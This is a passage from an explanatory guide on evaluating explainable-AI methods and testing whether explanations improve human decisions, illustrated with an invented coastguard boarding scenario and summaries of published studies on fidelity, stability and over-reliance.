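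Two checks that take less work catch gross failures. In the first, the tester scrambles the model's weights. If the explanation stays the same, it doesn't describe the model. Sarpong and Commey call this check necessary but not sufficient. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) describes the second, which is to run the explanation method on a transparent model, where the reasons for each output are known. The coastguard could run the supplier's software on its own four-term formula and see whether the software returns the right numbers.

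### A surrogate that agrees 95% of the time

Some suppliers explain a whole network with a surrogate, such as a short rule list that imitates its decisions. They usually describe its fidelity as the percentage of cases in which the two agree. Suppose a network recommends boarding 50 of 1,000 ships:

| Surrogate | Agrees on the 50 accepted | Agrees on the 950 rejected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
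| Always "do not board" | 0 (0%) | 950 (100%) | 95.0% |
| A real rule list | 40 (80%) | 931 (98%) | 97.1% |

The surrogate that always predicts "do not board" scores 95% and explains none of the recommendations. The rule list is far more useful, but its overall score is only about two points higher. Both would meet a contract requirement of "95% fidelity", so the supplier must report fidelity separately for accepted and rejected candidates. Even then, a surrogate can match the system's decisions for different reasons, as Rudin's criticism of the COMPAS surrogate showed.

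Explanations of single rejections also need a different test. B's rejection depends on signs it lacks, so the tester has to add one. Removing either of the signs B has would only lower its score further and leave it rejected, which wouldn't show the cause. If the explanation is that B needed a port call, adding one should make B eligible, and it does, with a score of 0.62.

Methods such as LIME, which learn from random variants of an input, often fail to explain why a system judged something harmless. They need some variants to be classified differently from the original, but Warnecke and colleagues found that randomly removing features seldom changed an app's classification from harmless to malicious, because few features indicate malice and many indicate the opposite. In some cases it was enough for 5% of the variants to change class, but in one Android system only 31% of harmless apps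 reached that level. An app that falls short may get an explanation consisting entirely of zeros. The same problem arises for ships with no warning signs, since removing things from their records can't make them suspicious.

### The six criteria of Warnecke and colleagues

Warnecke and colleagues proposed six criteria for judging explanation methods in security:

- **Descriptive accuracy** is how well an explanation picks out the factors that drive the decision. They measured it with a deletion test, removing more and more of the top factors and plotting the score. The smaller the area under the curve, the better the explanation.
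- **Sparsity** is how few factors the explanation marks as important. They rescaled the attributions and measured how many lay near zero. A result close to 1 means a short list.
- **Completeness** is whether the method gives a usable explanation for every possible input.
- **Stability** is whether repeated runs on the same input give the same answer. They measured the share of top factors that two runs had in common, usually out of ten.
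- **Efficiency** is whether explanations arrive without delaying an expert's normal work. They measured it in seconds per case.
- **Robustness** is whether an explanation stays tied to the decision when an opponent tries to separate them, since people can manipulate explanations. The authors judged it from published research and didn't measure it.

They used these criteria to evaluate six explanation methods on four neural networks. Two detect malicious Android apps, one detects malicious PDF files, and one looks for vulnerabilities in source code.

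LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, a method designed for security, run the model on random variants and don't need its weights. The other three methods read the weights. Gradients measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in each input. Integrated Gradients (IG) adds up these responses along a path from a blank input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. The table gives averages over the four networks:

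| Method | Descriptive accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity | Complete | Stability | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.43 | 0.89 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.45 | 0.87 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Gradients | 0.60 | 0.87 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.77 | No | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| LEMNA | 0.70 | 0.61 | No | 0.29 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.82 | 0.76 | No | 0.28 | 4.8 |

Warnecke and colleagues recommended integrated gradients (IG) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), or LIME if the model's weights are unavailable. They considered none of the six explanation methods they tested robust. The main lesson for a buyer is that testers can't use the methods that did best if the supplier keeps the weights secret, so the contract should give at least the tester access to them.

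The results differed widely between systems, which the averages don't show. On source code, LIME and IG had about the same descriptive accuracy (0.57 for both). On one of the Android systems, LIME scored 0.92 and IG 0.50.

### What later tests confirmed and changed

The finding on stability has held up in tests by Shreekumar and colleagues, who ran each explanation method twice, with different random seeds, on five security datasets. The top ten factors from the two runs overlapped by 12% to 56% for LIME and by 17% to 77% for SHAP. Methods without random sampling gave identical results both times.

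The ranking for sparsity changed. SHAP gave shorter lists than IG on four of the five datasets, but its explanations were generally less faithful. A supplier can always shorten a list by leaving out true reasons. (The researchers were promoting their own network with built-in explanations, which was up to 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the best alternative.)

Results from El-Mahmoud and colleagues make a perfect stability score less reassuring. Ordinary LIME gave exactly the same result on every run in six of their 12 cases, but the average overlap in those six cases fell to 0.575 with the version that respected the rules of network traffic. A supplier can also obtain a perfect score by fixing the random seed, which makes the software repeat the same random choices every time. Stability tests should therefore use a different seed for each run.

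No explanation method is consistently the best on fidelity. SHAP had the worst descriptive accuracy in a 2019 study, but it ranked first on the neural networks that El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested, with an average correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.57 for IG and 0.28 for LIME. The two studies used different data, settings and measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But a buyer can't rely on a published ranking and needs results from the system on offer.

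Completeness is also a problem outside security. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports that SHAP produced explanations made up of zeros for a model that classified food-security data from Madagascar almost perfectly. The dataset had only 253 cases, but the result shows why measuring a model's accuracy can't replace checking its explanations.

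Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, found that the speed of an explanation depends on the model as well as the method. A version of SHAP for decision trees took 701 seconds to explain 5,000 cases from a random forest, but 1.5 seconds for 5,000 from XGBoost. Tolay also tested a second kind of stability by changing the input slightly, keeping only changes that left the predicted class the same and barely moved the model's confidence. For the coastguard, such a change would be adding a few minutes to a silence of several hours. The faster XGBoost explanations were less stable, as their top factors changed more often than the random forest's.

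Arreche and Abdallah (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, applied the six criteria to intrusion detection and reported high robustness scores for IG, LRP and a related method. Their test differed from the attacks that concerned Warnecke and colleagues, so the scores don't overturn the earlier conclusion.

### Why two methods disagree about one ship

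Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the results disagree. By disagreement they meant that the methods gave different top factors, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a factor counted for or against the outcome. They didn't mind differences in the numbers themselves, because the methods use different scales.

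How much explanation methods disagree depends on whether a tester compares the factors they pick as most important or the order they rank them in. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten factors, but the factor LIME ranked first was only eleventh in SHAP's ranking.

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to choices built into each method, such as what it compares the case with and what it substitutes for a missing input. For example, Ship A's top factor changes from the silent transponder to the port call when its Shapley values are calculated by comparing it only with old tankers.

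A deletion test doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the test also relies on a comparison and confirms whichever explanation uses the same one. If the tester removes the silence by marking the transponder as working, the silence matters most. If the tester instead replaces each sign with its average among old tankers, the port call matters more than the silence, because removing the port call lowers A's score by 1.35 and removing the silence lowers it by 0.8.

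A buyer faced with two conflicting explanations can follow the steps that Sarpong and Commey propose:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and define the inputs in the same way. One may explain the score and the other the probability.
2. Check that they use the same comparison and treat missing inputs alike.
3. Run each method again with many more samples, to see how much of the difference is sampling error.
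4. Treat the conflict as real only if it survives these checks.

If explanation methods still disagree, taking a vote among them is a poor way to resolve it. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between methods as a sign that an explanation isn't the product of one technique, but cautions that it doesn't prove the model has learned something true. Methods can also agree because the model was trained to make them agree, which *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes a training goal. Averaging is no better, because, as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* notes, averaging two conflicting rankings produces a third that represents no consensus.

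The tester should go back to what the user needs to know. A commander might ask which sign, if false, would reverse the recommendation. Counterfactuals can show this without any attribution method. If the disputed reasons can't be checked this way, the screen should leave them out and show that the system has no reliable explanation for that ship. The buyer should write this rule down in advance. In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, in 86% of responses people either settled disagreements between methods with an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite, or did not know what to do.

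### An acceptance checklist

Suppliers often describe these properties in words. *UNAD+* (2026), a paper on detecting unknown network attacks, reports that its explanations "appeared broadly consistent across repeated inspection of representative cases". That may well be true, but a buyer can't use it to set a pass mark.

A pass mark also needs a sample size. If a test finds no failures in n cases, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, so 300 clean results rule out a rate much above 1%. If the system accepts only one ship in 20, the tester needs about 6,000 records to get 300 accepted ships. The records can be old or invented, and the ships don't need to be boarded, because fidelity concerns only what the software did.

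The supplier should repeat the tests whenever the model or the explanation method changes, even if the update leaves every decision the same. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that a result for one combination doesn't carry over to another, and *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines models that make the same predictions but get different SHAP attributions. Suppose every silent ship in the coastguard's records had also called at a listed port, and no other ship had. One model could rely on the silence and another on the port call, and both would make the same decisions on those records. They could then disagree about a ship that was silent because of a broken aerial and had not called at a listed port.

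The thresholds below are invented starting points for the coastguard. A buyer can use the reasons in the last column to set different figures.

| Check | How to test it | Threshold | What should set the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen matches calculation | Compare every displayed sign and number with the log | 100% | A mismatch is a software fault, so there is no reason to tolerate any |
| Top reason is the strongest | Remove each displayed sign in turn, using realistic records | 95% of accepted ships | How far the commander relies on the order when choosing what to verify |
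| Displayed reasons are enough | Keep only the displayed signs and rerun | Same decision for 98% of accepted ships | The cost of boarding for a reason nobody saw |
| Reasons for rejection are true | Make the change that the explanation names and rerun the whole system | 100% | The software can run this check itself before displaying the reason |
| Surrogate agrees with the model, if there is one | Count agreement separately for accepted and rejected ships | 90% of accepted, 99% of rejected | The harm of misunderstanding each kind, and how many ships are in each group |
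| No empty explanations | Run every type of ship, including odd and incomplete records | 100%, or a clear "no explanation available" | Opponents may look for the cases that the method can't explain |
| Same reasons each time | Run each ship 20 times with different seeds, then with tiny changes to the inputs | Same displayed signs in 95% of runs | Whether several people will read the file and compare notes |
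| Short enough to read | Count the displayed reasons | At most five, provided the "enough" test still passes | The commander's two minutes |
| Fast enough | Time the explanation, including after a correction | 5 seconds for 95% of ships | How much of the user's time is left for the decision |
| Resists manipulation | Independent security team reviews the system | No serious finding left open | The skill of likely opponents, since no test can prove that a method is safe |

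## Testing whether explanations lead to better decisions

An explanation can match the system's calculation exactly without improving the commander's decisions. To test whether it improves them, a tester gives people recommendations that the tester already knows to be right or wrong, and counts how many of each they follow or overrule. Following a wrong recommendation is over-reliance, which psychologists call automation bias, and overruling a right one is under-reliance, or algorithm aversion.

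Suppose the coastguard runs such a test with 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. The figures are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 12 | 15 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 8 = 80 | 76 + 5 = 81 |
| Under-reliance | 8/80 = 10% | 4/80 = 5% |
| Over-reliance | 12/20 = 60% | 15/20 = 75% |

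Accuracy rises by one percentage point, which the supplier could truthfully advertise as an improvement, but over-reliance rises from 60% to 75%. The explanations lead commanders to follow more recommendations, both correct and incorrect, for a total of 91 instead of 84. Accuracy improves slightly because most of the recommendations are correct.

A commander who followed all 100 recommendations without reading them would also make 80 correct decisions. Reviewing the recommendations without explanations therefore gains nothing overall, because the commanders prevent eight fruitless boardings but also let eight guilty ships go.

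Whether 81 correct decisions are better than 80 depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With explanations, the coastguard catches four more smugglers but also boards three more innocent ships. This is a net loss if boarding an innocent ship does more than 4/3 as much harm as missing a smuggler. Coastguards might disagree about whether it does, but few people would accept the same trade-off if the recommendations were for air strikes.

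It also depends on how often the system is right. If q is the share of right recommendations, and commanders go on following the same percentages of right and wrong ones, the explanations change accuracy by:

0.05q − 0.15(1 − q) = 0.20q − 0.15

The change in accuracy is zero when q, the share of cases the system gets right, is 0.75. For ships like A, where the system is right 62% of the time, the same explanations would lower accuracy by 2.6 points. A buyer who knew only the one-point gain could not have predicted this loss, so the supplier should report over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

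### Setting up the test

The test needs at least three randomly assigned groups: one works without the system, one sees recommendations alone, and one sees recommendations with explanations. A supplier who leaves out the second group will credit the explanations with gains that came from the recommendations. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled results from 27 articles. People with explained recommendations did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people with recommendations alone.

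Another useful test group would see an empty explanation, such as "The system considered all available information about this vessel." Miller cites research in which people believed they understood explanations that contained no useful information. If the empty explanation changes decisions as much as the real one, the real one's content isn't helping.

The wrong recommendations should be mistakes the system has actually made. Participants also need the information they would have on duty, such as the report about A's aerial, because without it they could overrule a recommendation only by guessing.

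People may be more careless with a system that is nearly always right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found significantly more over-reliance on consistently accurate automation than on automation whose accuracy varied. Making half the recommendations in a test wrong would produce more data on over-reliance, but it could also make commanders look more vigilant than they will be after months at sea with a system that is rarely wrong.

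A test that covers only the system's recommendations would also miss the cases it wrongly failed to flag. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which users act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. To measure omissions, the tester should include some ships that the system wrongly rejected, such as a version of B that did call at a listed port, and count how many participants ask about them. In a security team's test, these would be real intrusions that the software had hidden as routine scans.

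The test also needs enough decisions to distinguish a real improvement from chance. With 100 decisions in each group, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 11 points, so a one-point gain could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 12,000 decisions in each group. Over-reliance is easier to measure because the change is larger. With 150 wrong recommendations in each group, a test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of these that commanders accept. If one recommendation in five is wrong, each group must make 750 decisions. Each group could do this with 25 commanders assessing 30 ships each, which would take each commander an hour at two minutes a ship.

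These calculations assume that every decision is independent, but a commander who trusts the system too readily will tend to do so in all 30 decisions, so the test needs more commanders than calculated. A small service may not have 50 commanders to spare. It can instead show each commander half the ships with explanations and half without, chosen at random. But commanders may then apply what they learn from the explanations to the ships shown without them.

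### Why trust and satisfaction are poor measures

Questionnaires cost less than testing users on decisions with known answers, and suppliers like the results. DARPA's explainable-AI programme was more careful. Gunning and Aha report that it set out to assess users' understanding, trust and task performance, so it did not treat one as a measure of another.

Trust scores can fail to show how often people will follow wrong advice from AI, as Kahn and colleagues found. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in AI was 0.61 among West Point cadets and 0.59 among comparable members of the public, but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. In a statistical model, neither attitudes to AI nor background in it significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. The questions were about AI in general. A questionnaire about a particular system might predict more, but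 buyers shouldn't assume it will.

Users can even be more satisfied with a less effective design. Miller describes experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that forced people to think for themselves reduced over-reliance somewhat, but participants liked those designs least. A buyer who chose the design participants liked best would have chosen one that did less to prevent mistakes.

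If the coastguard wants to ask about trust, it can ask commanders after each ship how likely the recommendation is to be right. Suppose they answer 80% on average for the right recommendations and 78% for the wrong ones. Their confidence is then almost useless for deciding which recommendations to overrule, even if its overall level looks reasonable. An explanation that moved those averages to 85% and 50% would be valuable because commanders' confidence would better distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones.

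### How people treat advice without reasons

Two of the larger experiments on military decision support tested how people behave when given advice without explanations. They provide a baseline, but they can't show whether explanations improve decisions.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. They had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft before giving an answer. They then received advice from what the survey described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

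People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. The estimated rate was 20% among those with the least background, 25% at its peak, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to beginners' overconfidence, where a little knowledge makes people too sure of themselves. If that is right, a half-day introduction to AI could make a commander more inclined to trust AI advice uncritically. However, the survey compared people whose backgrounds already differed and did not test the effect of training.

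Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, hardly better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice from any source.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a picture guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

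These percentages understate over-reliance because they include many trials in which the advice was right. The researchers estimated that, when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. A buyer comparing two reports of over-reliance should check that both divide by the number of wrong recommendations.

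Under-reliance appeared to be far more common. Kahn and colleagues classed 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's as failures to follow correct advice. They counted people as following advice only if they switched answers, and say they analysed trials where the advice contradicted the first answer. But with 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, about 524 easy rounds would have included AI advice, and the analysis has 516 trials. It therefore seems to cover nearly all of them, in which case some of the "failures" were cadets who were already right and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues also caution that the measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own judgment.

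The study can't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, and took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. They also responded more than the public to descriptions of how well the adviser had been tested. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished the two. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other. A supplier's exaggerated claim about testing might therefore mislead trained officers more than the public.

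### Trials of explanations in defence research

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the largest trial of explanations with military participants. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces its account of two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of a real system used in targeting and tested how it affected decisions about strikes. They found strong evidence of under-reliance, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, despite widespread fears of over-reliance. Explanations reduced this under-reliance and, according to the researchers, led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

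This evidence is important because the participants came from a military that uses such systems. But reduced aversion only means that people became more willing to use the advice. In the invented coastguard test, explanations also reduced under-reliance from 10% to 5%, but over-reliance rose. To show that explanations improved decisions about strikes, an experiment would have to include wrong recommendations, and participants would have to overrule more of them when given explanations. Caution in an experiment also doesn't guarantee caution in a war, when officers may have hundreds of recommendations to get through.

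The University of Melbourne reports that, in work for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, people did better on a resource-allocation task and trusted the AI planning agent more with explanations than without. Both groups had the agent's help, which is the right comparison for testing explanations. The university's summary gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the improvement, so a buyer can't tell whether the gain would justify the cost. The work led to a further three-year project on explanations for intelligence analysts in complex maritime scenarios, which is closer to the coastguard's problem.

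*Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium*, a retrospective by one of the teams in DARPA's programme, reports that showing heat maps, sentences and lists of features beside a system's answers had limited benefits, for example in teaching people to identify birds. Many teams in the programme got better results when users could interact with explanations. The retrospective's team later let users edit an explanation, and the system changed its behaviour to match. For the coastguard, this would be like entering the broken aerial and seeing a new score.

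In *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University tested whether explanations helped people understand an AI playing a simple strategy game. They divided 124 participants into four groups, which saw no explanations, heat maps of what the AI attended to, bars showing the rewards it expected from each move, or both heat maps and bars. Participants predicted 14 of the AI's decisions, then described how they thought it worked.

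Only the group with both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the group with none. Predictions varied greatly between situations in every group, and there was no evidence that anyone improved with practice. So a person can describe a system better without reliably predicting what it will do next. The participants were not soldiers, and neither measure tests whether a person would know when to overrule the system.

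*From transparency to trust*, a doctoral project on military object detection, may fill part of this gap. Its planned experiment will examine whether explanations support justified trust or encourage over-reliance when the system's reliability changes. A coastguard could realistically face such changes because smugglers adapt their methods.

### What the pooled results show

Outside defence, there are enough experiments to combine their results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

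On average, people and software together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, but considerably better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. Which comparison is more relevant depends on whether the buyer can let the software decide alone. If the law requires a person to decide, improving on the unaided coastguard commander is a real benefit. If software could legally do the task alone, adding a person may worsen performance.

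The result also depended on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, working together gave a gain of 0.46 over the better of the two, but when the AI outperformed them, there was a loss of 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
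| Identify birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is a hypothesis, but it gives the coastguard a reason to look first at the group that works without the system. If commanders working alone are right about 85 ships in 100 and the system is right about 80, they have a fair chance of catching its mistakes. If they are right about only 60, a better screen may not help much.

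Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference to performance in these experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to focus less on both and more on dividing the work sensibly between the person and the AI. Only three of the experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. The coastguard could do this by having the formula calculate the score and asking the commander only about things the formula doesn't include, such as the aerial and the sea.

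The results varied greatly between experiments, so the average may conceal explanations that help in one task and do harm in another. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on factors such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check. The average result justifies doubt about a supplier's general claim that explanations improve decisions, but it doesn't settle whether a particular system's explanations would help a particular commander.

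Haag's newer, narrower analysis found a small benefit from adding explanations to AI advice. It compared 7,706 participants with and without explanations in choices between fixed options. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation alone (attributions, counterfactuals or examples of similar cases) made no significant difference. A buyer therefore has little reason to pay extra for counterfactuals to improve decisions in general, though they may answer a question that commanders need to ask.

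One objection is that most experiments give people little chance to get better at using the system. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on human–AI collaboration should help people learn to adapt how they work with the AI, and should test this learning. A commander who hears what each boarding team found might discover over a year that the system performs poorly on fishing boats. A one-hour test would miss this learning, so the coastguard should repeat the test after some months of use and include cases with feedback in the training.

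### Why reasons can make wrong advice more convincing

The main difficulty for the coastguard is that the system can give the same accurate explanation for an innocent ship as for a guilty one, so if the explanation makes the commander more confident, it does so in both cases.

Experiments give some support to Wood's worry that explanations make systems seem safer than they are. Miller reports that in studies by Buçinca and colleagues and by Gajos and Mamykina, explanations did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. Those researchers attribute this to people not paying attention to the explanations. Miller's own group also found that many expert board gamers using an AI assistant barely engaged with its recommendations or its reasons, and that their decisions did not improve significantly.

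An explanation can affect people who don't read it, because its presence suggests that a reason exists and that somebody could check it. People who do read it face another problem. Miller thinks that seeing a recommendation makes people fixate on it and look for evidence in its favour, and an ordinary explanation supplies that evidence. The commander sees three reasons for boarding A, but has to remember without help that A's cargo papers are in order.

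An explanation can also lead people to misuse what they already know. Haag cites an experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which explanations changed how much weight people gave to the available information, and their performance fell. A commander who sees "silent transponder" at the top of every list might start to treat silence as proof of smuggling, even for ships the system has not scored.

Explanations do sometimes work. Miller lists three studies with better results, and the Melbourne experiments are another example. An explanation is likely to help when it makes a wrong recommendation easier to detect, usually because the recommendation then takes less effort to check.

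Suppose checking a sign takes five minutes of telephone calls. Checking all three signs for A takes 15 minutes, so a commander with two minutes will check none of them. If the screen shows each source and the commander can open it with one click, a check might take 30 seconds, and all three would take a minute and a half. Suppose also that, in every 100 ships like A, 15 of the 38 innocent ships and none of the guilty ones have a sign that the source plainly contradicts. Each ship has only three signs, so one false sign makes it ineligible. The commander overrules those 15 recommendations, and the share of boardings that find a violation rises from 62% to 62/85, or 73%.

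A chart of attributions would not have this effect, because the commander can't check whether +1.60 is the correct contribution of a silent transponder, and checking it wouldn't reveal whether the ship was smuggling. Even the easy check can't clear the remaining 23 innocent ships, because all their signs are true. Only information from outside the system could clear them.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review of automation bias that reached a similar conclusion. It found that the most effective designs encourage users to assess outputs critically and verify them independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

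### Asking the user to judge first

One way to prevent fixation is to hide the recommendation until the user has made a decision. The commander looks at the ships' records, marks which ships to board, and only then sees the system's list. If the list differs from the commander's choices, the screen shows the sign or rule that accounts for the difference.

The evidence for this is modest. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs, which they called cognitive forcing. According to Miller, the designs slightly reduced over-reliance, mainly by helping people to disregard wrong recommendations, but did not significantly change overall performance. In the coastguard's test, commanders who judged first might follow ten wrong recommendations instead of 15, but only 70 right ones instead of 76. Including the ten wrong recommendations they rejected, they would make 80 correct decisions, one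 fewer than before. Whether this is an improvement depends again on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

People who answer before seeing the advice may become too reluctant to change their answer. Everyone in the aircraft experiments had to answer first, and the cadets seldom changed their minds. No group saw the advice before answering, so the experiments can't show how much of this reluctance came from answering first.

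Dodge and colleagues found better results when they made prediction part of a longer routine. They adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to learn from exercises. A facilitator first explains the setting and the AI's objective. For each decision, the participant says what should happen, watches what happens, explains why, and records what they learned. At the end, the participant draws general lessons from all the decisions.

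Experienced gamers who followed this routine found more of the AI's reasoning flaws, and were right about a larger share of the flaws they reported, than gamers who had the same explanations without the routine. The researchers did not test prediction separately from the other steps, so the improvement may have come from those steps. The gamers were also inspecting an AI and had no decision to make, so the routine is more suitable for the coastguard's testers and for training commanders than for use at sea.

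Judging first also helps the buyer by recording what the commander would have done without the system. If commanders change their minds on 200 ships after seeing the system's recommendations, and boarding teams find violations on only 90 of those ships, the coastguard has a warning it would not get from a questionnaire. It can't make this check for ships that nobody boards. Commanders also need a reason to take the first judgment seriously, since anyone in a hurry can tick a box at random to reveal the list.

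### Evidence for and against each option

Miller's remedy is for decision support to stop making recommendations. He describes two friends to illustrate this. Bluster always says what to do and defends it, while Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives the evidence for and against it. Most decision support behaves like Bluster, and Miller thinks it should be more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

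In the coastguard's version, the commander selects A and sees the silent transponder, the port call and the new owner as evidence for boarding, and the matching cargo papers as evidence against. For B, the commander sees two signs in favour, no recorded port call, and a gap in the record that could hide one. The tool doesn't display a recommendation such as "Board A". It should still present a manageable shortlist, because a commander can't ask about a ship without knowing that it is there.

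Miller bases the idea on research into how experts make decisions. They use intuition to find a few likely options and then look for evidence on each, and good ones also look for evidence against the option they favour. Miller argues that contrastive explanations do not support this process, because they give reasons for the system's choice and against the alternatives. Someone who asks "why not B?" learns what is wrong with B but not what might make it a good choice.

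Miller's argument is plausible, but he makes it in a position paper that proposes research still to be done. He mentions that all but three of more than 100 people surveyed during a talk preferred Prudence. The survey measured satisfaction, which is weak evidence of whether Prudence's friends make better decisions, since Buçinca's participants disliked the designs that worked best.

Hiding the system's recommendation could throw away useful information where the system alone is more accurate than the commander alone. (For the coastguard's formula, hiding it would make little difference, since any commander who knows the rule can easily work out the recommendation.) Users can also fixate without a recommendation, by looking up evidence only on a favourite ship. The screen could reduce this by always showing the evidence against an option first, or by requiring the commander to give a second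 option before confirming.

Evaluative AI makes no recommendations, so its users can't follow a wrong one. A supplier's claim that it eliminates over-reliance would therefore be true only by definition, and wouldn't show that users make better decisions. The test should compare how many innocent ships users board and how many guilty ships they miss with evaluative AI and with ordinary recommendations, given the same ships and time limit.

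### Testing at the speed of the job

Each of these remedies takes time. Horowitz and Kahn found that people were about three percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds, but in those rounds they had less time and the aircraft were more heavily hidden, so the difference can't be attributed to time alone. The time limit also applied to participants' own look at the aircraft, not to the advice, and relying more on advice after a poor look may be reasonable.

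Haste and stress can make people rely too little on a machine as well as too much. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. A tester who expects only over-reliance under pressure would miss this kind of mistake.

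Reading an explanation also takes time away from the user's other work. Suppose a security analyst spends two minutes on each alert, handles 240 in an eight-hour shift and decides 80% of them correctly. An explanation that raises accuracy to 81% but adds 20 seconds per alert leaves time for only 205. Correct decisions fall from 192 to 166, and 35 alerts go unread. The tester should therefore count correct decisions per shift as well as per alert.

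The coastguard can measure the effect of time pressure by running its test twice, once with the commander's two minutes and once with the analyst's 20. Suppose that people who see explanations follow 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations when they have two minutes, but only six when they have 20 minutes. In that case, the explanation should appear on the analyst's screen, because the analyst has time to check it. The commander's screen should show the analyst's name, what the analyst checked and what they could not confirm.
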